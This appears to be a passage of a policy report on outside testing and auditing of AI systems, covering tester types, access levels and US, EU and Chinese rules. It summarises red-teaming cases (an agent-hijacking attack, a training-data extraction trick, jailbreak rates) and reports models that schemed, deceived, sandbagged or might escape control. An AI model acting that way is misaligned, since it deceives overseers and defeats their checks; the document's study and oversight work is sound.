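Developers can reply that they are the best people to test their own systems. They know how they trained a model, can examine every snapshot of it, and have far more computing power and staff than any outside group. They probably find most of the faults themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer that releases a dangerous system may also face lawsuits and lose customers, whereas an outside tester on a fixed fee may lose very little by missing a fault.

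Aviation regulators have long accepted similar reasoning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In March 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that it would need roughly 10,000 more staff to do all this work itself. By then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false sensor readings had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

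A congressional investigation in 2020 found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

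Boeing's engineers had run a useful test and got an alarming result. An outside laboratory might never have thought of that test, so the case gives little reason to stop manufacturers from testing, but it is a strong reason to have someone else vouch for the results as well. The employees approving the aircraft on the FAA's behalf worked for Boeing, and they could keep the agency from learning what Boeing knew.

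Financial audits already divide the work this way. A company keeps its own books, and the auditor checks a sample and signs an opinion. The makers of the medical chatbot could run the 3,000 questions and have their own doctors grade the answers. They would then give an auditor every answer, including those from earlier attempts, and the auditor's doctors would re-grade a random sample of 300 final answers. If the company's doctors had passed 30 dangerous answers, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them while grading only a tenth of the answers. The company could correct factual errors in the auditor's report but not rewrite its conclusions.

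Re-grading covers only the questions already asked, so the auditor also needs the right to add its own, such as questions about photographs of tablets. The developer would remain liable for any harm, even after an auditor approves the system. But liability alone is a weak safeguard when people can't trace the harm to its cause. A patient who takes a bad combination of painkillers may never connect her illness with the chatbot and so never sue.

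A harder objection is that staff may look for fewer faults, or record fewer, if an outsider will see every failure. The auditor can limit this by agreeing on a list of tests with the company before the results come in, and by asking about any listed test the company did not run.

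## Who should carry out the tests, and what they need to see

The doctor who re-grades the medical chatbot's answers could work for an accounting firm, a government laboratory or a charity. She could even work for a rival chatbot company. Organisations of all these kinds have tested AI systems, so anyone choosing between them has some records to go on. Roughly, they compare like this:

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness | What it can do about a fault |
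|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Secret knowledge of weapons and hacking | Ministers can redirect it | Warn the developer and other agencies |
| Non-profit evaluator | Deep knowledge of frontier models | Few staff; needs developers' cooperation | Publish, within agreed limits |
| Private auditor or certifier | Can hire and grow quickly | The developer usually pays | Withhold its approval |
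| Rival developer | Skill and computing power | Competes with the company it tests | Tell the other company, or publish |
| Outside researcher | Large numbers, fresh ideas | Sees only what the public sees | Report the fault, or publish |

### Government institutes

In 2023, Britain set up the body that became AISI, with an initial £100 million. The United States announced an institute the same year and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. These institutes can use knowledge that few others may lawfully hold. For example, a charity can ask a model how to build a nuclear weapon, but it has no legal way to check whether the answer would work.

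In one case, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 system that could browse the web and act for its user. OpenAI had given the institute early access, and the institute's team kept attacking the system after launch. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. The team combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time and gave it remote control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

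AISI began working on the same system's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and later worked on GPT-5's. OpenAI gave it helpful-only versions of the models and let it read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations for danger. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, but they are decent evidence that government teams can find faults a developer has missed.

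CAISI works by agreement with developers. Its first agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major models before and after release. They were voluntary and gave it no power to stop a launch. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't seem to have made CAISI the official tester. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators without defining who qualifies, so a developer could presumably choose CAISI or somebody else.

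A government institute also depends on the government of the day. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary presented the findings as a sign of American dominance. The findings may well be right, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests. Outsiders can't do that with an unreleased American model, so a political slant in its test results would be much harder to detect. New York announced its own testing centre in November 2026, too recently for it to have a track record.

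### Non-profit evaluators

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Over four weeks, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. A test done only at release would have missed many of these agents. The companies probably would not have shown one another the same material.

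METR has also publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this view but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

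In 2025 Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It advised Anthropic not to release that version even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived more than any model Apollo had studied. Anthropic judged that further training had largely fixed the problem and released a later version. Apollo's advice was useful, but Anthropic alone decided whether the fix was good enough.

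These groups are small, and they often have to criticise the developers whose invitations they depend on. In the comments on the forum post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research calls this tension "pretty concerning" but thinks Redwood mostly escapes it, since losing its official ties with developers would be "by no means an existential threat". Losing such ties could threaten the survival of an organisation that mainly does pre-release testing.

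### Private auditors and certifiers

Private firms can grow faster. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, where they will attack models, test safeguards and assess alignment. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards exist yet for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

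An older case shows how a private audit can mislead without containing a false statement. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software that scores job applicants, announced that an audit by the consultancy ORCAA had found its assessments to "work as advertised" on fairness. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and pointed out that it covered one narrow use of the software and not the facial analysis that had drawn most of the criticism. ORCAA may have done exactly what it was hired to do, but most people who saw the announcement would have thought the audit covered the whole product.

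In January 2025 Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, certified that Anthropic met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An assessor checks whether the company has proper procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. The standard sets no limit on how much a model may help with a chemical weapon, so a company could in principle hold the certificate, follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model. A newer scheme from the American accountants' institute and the firm AIUC comes closer to testing the product. Desai says it combines a review of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

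### Rival developers

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some external filters switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse such as drug synthesis and planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Each company had tests that the other had not thought of, and the computing power to run them.

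All the models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that American companies and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to do this, but a company could exaggerate a competitor's faults, or go easy on them because the competitor will soon be testing its own model. Deep access would also reveal trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a common standards body, which could use some of their expertise without any one of them judging a competitor.

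### Outside researchers

In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the chatbot reproduced pieces of its training text, including real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI hadn't commissioned the work, and the attack was so odd that a planned audit could easily have missed it.

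People who do this work take a legal risk. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so a company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. Supporters of this work want a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith, for example by reporting faults privately first and not keeping personal data. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to people who follow established good practice, and would word it so that nobody escapes responsibility for real damage.

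The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* says there is no clear way to know which evaluators to trust, and describes a framework for outsiders to disclose flaws. It seems easier to judge what people do with a flaw than their credentials. Anyone, whether a professor or a teenager, who reports a jailbreak and waits 90 days before publishing it has behaved well.

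### Private testing, public testing

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, some of them non-profit, to do most of the auditing under public oversight. They argue that governments can't supply all the necessary expertise, staff and speed, and that letting companies audit themselves has a poor record in other industries. Others want a government body to assess and approve AI systems before release. That body wouldn't depend on AI companies for business, and a law could let it demand documents and block a release. But it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

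Developers have preferred to decide for themselves when and how to use outside evaluators. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report by the large developers' industry group on its members' practices, describes bringing in outsiders "where appropriate", at times and depths that suit the model and the risk. The industry's position has since moved, and OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators.

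The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software as an example of a badly designed scheme, since its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the center is also concerned about "regulatory moats", which form when only the largest companies can afford to comply. It also worries that industry proposals mostly cover catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

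Bogen, the center's chief technologist, told Rubio-Licht that besides testers, testing needs standards of measurement, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibility. The duty to fix problems may be the most important of these, because Apollo, METR and CAISI all reported real problems, and in each case the developer decided what to do next.

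No single kind of tester is best for every system. A government laboratory should test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, while an organisation like METR is better placed to judge whether agents inside a company might escape the company's control. Neither has special expertise in painkillers, so the medical chatbot needs a team more like the one at the university hospital that exposed the faults in the sepsis alarm, and a regulator able to act on that team's findings.

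### What the tester gets to see

Suppose our doctor can use only the public website. Filters may hide what the model would otherwise say, usage limits may keep her from asking enough questions, and she can't start until patients are already using the chatbot. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) group deeper access into three kinds.

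With black-box access, an auditor sends questions to the model and reads its answers, before release and, if necessary, with the filters off. If the auditor can also read the model's written reasoning, they have a better chance of telling whether it failed a task or chose not to do it.

With grey-box access, she sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These probabilities multiply, so the chance of an exact answer made up of the words w₁ to wₙ is

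P(answer) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a patient asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, and the model would begin its answer with "Yes" three times in 10,000. A doctor who tests the model by asking this question 3,000 times still has about a 41% chance of never seeing that answer. If she can read the model's probabilities for the first word, she finds it in one attempt. Dangerous answers can also begin in other ways, so she would have to check several openings.

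White-box access lets an auditor examine everything inside the model and retrain it. She could look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. If she suspects the model is deliberately underperforming, she could train it briefly on the task and see whether a hidden ability appears.

Even complete access to the model does not show an auditor how the company behaved. Internal documents can show her what the training data contained, which version patients will get and how many earlier attempts failed. Staff interviews help her learn which documents to request. An engineer might mention that a colleague objected to the launch, or that the team stopped running a test in March. An inspector could miss a fact like Boeing's simulator result after weeks of examining the aircraft, but learn it in an hour by interviewing the right pilot.

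Charnock and colleagues suggest matching testers' access to the size of the change. Black-box access with a little information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities might require white-box access and full documentation. That is sensible, although the developer often can't know how big the change is until somebody tests the new model.

Each additional level of access also increases the amount of information that could be leaked or stolen. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and an evaluator with several clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. Software can also let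 a tester run some white-box analyses without receiving the weights.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Even an auditor with extensive access may have to assume that the company has shown her the right things. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly vouch for the properties of a particular system. Our doctor would test the version the company sent her and trust the company to give patients the same one. At level 2, she sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. She might compare the version she tested with the company's release records and ask engineers about any differences, but she would still be assuming that nobody had altered the records.

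Level 3 makes fewer assumptions than level 2 and covers more of the company's systems and procedures. At level 4 the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company, even if managers have forged records, coached staff and trained a second model at an undisclosed site. Rival governments might want this level before relying on audits of each other's developers.

The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and calls for research and pilot projects to change that. The technical obstacle is getting evidence the company can't fake. To catch the forged records, an auditor would need, for instance, a reliable trace from the chips themselves of which model ran on them and when. She would also need enough skilled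 people to follow everything a large company does.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably comes closer to level 2 than the 2025 assessments did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked three months earlier.

### Time, secrets and publication

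Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, but it will struggle to write new ones for what is new about the model or to repeat a strange result until it understands the cause. More time doesn't remove the need to prepare new tests. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and wrote that to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone, it would first need to develop more hard tasks. Evaluators therefore need money and staff to develop tests between visits, as well as enough time with each model.

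A long testing window also burdens the developer, whose staff must support the testers while the launch is on hold. Starting earlier would help. Evaluators who already work inside the company can study snapshots of the model during training, so that before release they only need to check what has changed.

Outsiders with this much access will learn things the company wants to keep private, often for good reasons. Exact jailbreak instructions help attackers, and Anthropic said its redactions from METR's November assessment protected information that could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

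More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed firmer terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, and full editorial control. The company could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect things like security, privacy and important intellectual property. Evaluators could speak directly to the company's board, and the company could not retaliate by suing them over reasonable work. The signatories also ask each company to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

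The last request would help readers of a redacted report, who can't see the evidence and have to trust the evaluator's conclusions. They have more reason to trust those conclusions if two organisations with different backgrounds have seen the same secret material and agree. Brundage and colleagues add that the board, and in some cases a regulator, should get the full report.

### Who checks the auditors

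Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and METR and SecureBio were among the first to adopt it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs with a developer and pending job offers, and the standard can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. No code of conduct could remove that fear while developers decide who gets access, so the criticism is partly of the whole voluntary system.

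Desai makes a related complaint about the White House accord. It doesn't define competence, independence or a conflict of interest, so one developer could keep its promise with a rigorous assessment and another could keep the same promise with a weak one. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods and an independent check on the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules could well bring it business, but the gap is still real. She concedes that assurance firms like hers aren't automatically qualified for every part of the job. She thinks the work needs both people who understand how models behave and people with experience of checking evidence and controls.

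Some American states have begun to write rules on who may audit AI systems. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026 that work together. SB 813 has a state agency bring interested groups together to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. In Virginia, HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study the licensing of such organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could take up in early 2027. Illinois has gone straight to requiring yearly audits of frontier developers.

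A register lets the state remove a bad auditor, but being on it doesn't prove that an auditor is any good. Much will depend on the standards that come out of SB 813. The ban on unregistered audits could also do harm. If officials read "audit" broadly, a university group that tests a chatbot without asking permission might be breaking the law.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron. The board registers audit firms, sets standards that a government agency must approve, and can punish or bar firms. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and review selected audits. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would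 also fund the evaluators.

The accounting board's results suggest that such a body can do only so much. In 2023, two decades after its creation, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many of the audits because they are riskier, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But accountants have agreed rules and a large trained profession, which AI auditors so far lack. An AI board would also need inspectors who can judge tests of frontier models, and most people who can do that already work for the developers or for the evaluators the board would inspect.

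## What makes testing mandatory: the rules in force and proposed

A register of qualified auditors has little effect if no developer has to hire one. Most of the outside tests described so far took place because a developer agreed to them. Several governments have begun to require parts of this work by law, but the requirements differ so much that "mandatory testing" is a misleading name for some of them.

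### Five steps of obligation

The weakest step is a voluntary pledge, in which the chatbot's maker promises to have it tested but may drop the promise later. A pledge has some legal weight because a company that claims to test and doesn't may be deceiving its customers, but openly dropping the pledge isn't deceptive.

A duty to disclose requires a company to publish what it has done about safety. If its doctors checked only 50 questions, it can say so and still obey the law, though it may lose customers.

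A well-drafted duty to test specifies what kind of tests a company must run and by when, but it may still let the company design the tests and evaluate the results itself.

A company that must be audited has to let an outsider check it against a standard. The standard could be a limit on dangerous answers or the company's own written procedures. If it is the procedures, the auditor might never ask the chatbot a question.

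Finally, the law can require approval before release. The company then can't launch until an authority, or a certifier the authority recognises, agrees.

These steps don't always build on one another. Approval can rest on documents alone, and the FDA clears most AI medical devices without requiring tests on patients. It is therefore more useful to ask four questions about each law. Does it require a test? Must the test happen before release? Must an outsider run or check it? Can anyone stop the release if the result is bad?

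| Regime | Who is covered | Test before release? | Outsider involved? | Power to stop a release? | Maximum penalty | Start or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No | Auditor of internal controls | No | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million revenue | Only as the company's own framework provides | Not required | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
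| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million revenue | Only as the company's own framework provides | Not required | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million revenue | Only as the company's own framework provides | Yearly compliance audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
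| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk" | Yes | Usually, for companies that signed the Code of Practice | No advance approval; the Commission can restrict or recall | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems for hiring, credit, exams and similar uses | Yes | Only for some systems | Yes, where an outside certificate is needed | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 in regulated products |
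| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public | Yes | Officials review and test | Yes | Suspension, and fines under other laws | August 15, 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Three tiers of frontier developer | As the framework provides, within federal minimum rules | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill, not passed |
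| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Developers above a computing threshold | Yes | Government testers | Yes, until testing is done | At least $1 million a day | Bill, not passed |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced models | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | Yes | Not published | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| Australia's guardrails | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Yes | Optional | Not settled | Not settled | Proposed 2024, dropped 2025 |

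Among the rules in force, only China's answer all four questions with a clear yes for an ordinary chatbot.

### A pledge with deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a committee of directors to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

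The accord originally had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

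The order of these deadlines is odd, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would apply. An auditor hired this early could improve the draft standards, but she would then be judging rules she had helped to write.

Neither an audit of controls nor certification to the ISO standard has to include a test of a model. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and any of the six signatories can leave without penalty.

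### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

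The law therefore indirectly requires testing. A company that promises in its framework to red-team before every launch breaks the law if it doesn't. But the company writes the framework, and the law mostly lists the subjects to cover without stating how much testing is enough. For example, the framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment", as opposed to a duty to be audited.

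The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. The harm has to come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about painkillers meets neither condition, even if it harms thousands of patients one at a time. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so none of the three laws requires anyone to test the medical chatbot's advice.

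New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations.

California and New York both considered stricter rules. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended act has no such ban. Developers would not have needed approval before release under either ban, since they would have judged the risk themselves and a court might have disagreed later. But both bans would have made some releases illegal,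 which neither state's current law does.

### Illinois audits the company once a year

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws and uses the same thresholds.

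From January 1, 2028, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and launch reports. The auditor must have proven competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

These rules prohibit the most blatant conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reforms, and can hire a different one the following year.

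The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

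Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act also lets officials request the report, but the permitted redactions still apply. State enforcers may therefore see no more of the report than the public does.

None of this involves approving a model before launch. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model, but launches one in February 2028 without that test. The auditor starts work in the autumn, notices the missing test and reports it in December. The company publishes the finding in January 2029, 11 months after the launch. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Nobody else can sue under the act, and it gives no official the power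 to withdraw the model.

A careful reader of the launch report might have noticed sooner, because the report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A materially false statement in it would be a separate violation. The company could instead delete the promise about biologists from its framework, launch the model the same day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The auditor would see the change, but the company would have complied with the law.

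From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about safety. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

There is a reasonable case for auditing the company instead of each model. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, so a yearly audit would cover at least three versions. Few outsiders could examine each version properly without delaying its launch. A yearly audit can also cover what a model test would miss, such as who in the company has the authority to stop a launch. Latham & Watkins expects even this lighter duty to strain the supply of qualified auditors.

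### Europe requires tests, mostly by the developer

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and to reduce the risks it finds. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The article doesn't specify when the evaluation must happen, but one of the act's recitals says it should happen in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that the testing may be internal or external.

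The call for outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to its own staff. It may skip the outside evaluators only if the new model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

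Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since outside evaluators are scarce and a minor update may not need a fresh team. But the company itself first judges whether a model is "similarly safe", and if it compares each model only with the previous one, small declines in safety can add up. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they meet the act's requirements.

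Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of launch, but they don't have to wait for a reply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, demand that a provider reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. However, it will usually use these powers after a model's release.

Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or grades exams. Article 9 of the act requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This prevents a company from setting the thresholds after seeing the results, though the company still sets them itself.

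The provider then has to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this check itself. An outside certifier, called a notified body, must do it for some biometric systems and for many products that already required one, such as most medical software. A company would probably need a certificate from a notified body to sell its chatbot to doctors as a tool for choosing treatments, but probably not to sell a general-purpose chatbot that patients happen to ask about painkillers.

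The EU has postponed the start of its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product.

### China sets pass marks

China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. Officials review the documents and try the service themselves, and the company can't lawfully launch unless they accept its filing. The rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in China.

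A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets numerical pass marks for the assessment:

- From a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, the assessor draws at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a set of questions the service ought to refuse, the assessor draws at least 300, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them.
- From a set of ordinary questions, the assessor again draws at least 300, and the service may refuse no more than 5%.
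- People check at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

The limit on needless refusals is a good idea that Western laws lack. The 90% mark is lenient because it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, while the imagined medical chatbot gave dangerous advice in only 0.7% of its first-test answers. A single sample of 1,000 is also imprecise near that mark, so a service with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about one time in six.

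The company may do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. It also builds its own question bank, so it can train the model on the questions. The officials' tests partly make up for this, but much of what they look for is political. The first category in the standard's list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the government. The list also covers discrimination, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers from specialised services such as medical information.

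China's example therefore shows that a state can make hundreds of companies pass a test before launch. It is weaker evidence that such tests make the public safer, because a chatbot can fail for criticising the government and pass despite giving mediocre medical advice. The officials have no stake in the developer's profits, but they are not neutral about what a chatbot says.

### Australia's abandoned guardrails

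In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required testing before use, monitoring afterwards and a conformity assessment by the developer, an outside body or a regulator. Unlike the American state laws, they would also have placed duties on deployers, so a hospital that put a chatbot on its website might have had to test its own version. In December 2025 the government dropped the package in its National AI Plan, which relies instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

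### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House in July with co-sponsors from both parties. It sets three tiers of requirements, all for models above 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire an independent verification organisation as well.

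The bill's audit resembles the one in Illinois, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the auditor by promising very little.

The verification organisation would have a harder job than the auditor because it would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, and a company can follow its own rules perfectly and still have inadequate safeguards. It would need a federal licence and have access to records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first. It would also have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't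 carry out. But the developer would still choose and hire it.

Safeguards count as adequate under the bill if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths. The expected loss is 10 deaths, and the verifier might accept this for a model likely to save many more lives through medical research. A critic could object that nobody can estimate such a probability reliably, or that the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The bill leaves the verifier to propose methods for making the judgement and the government to approve them.

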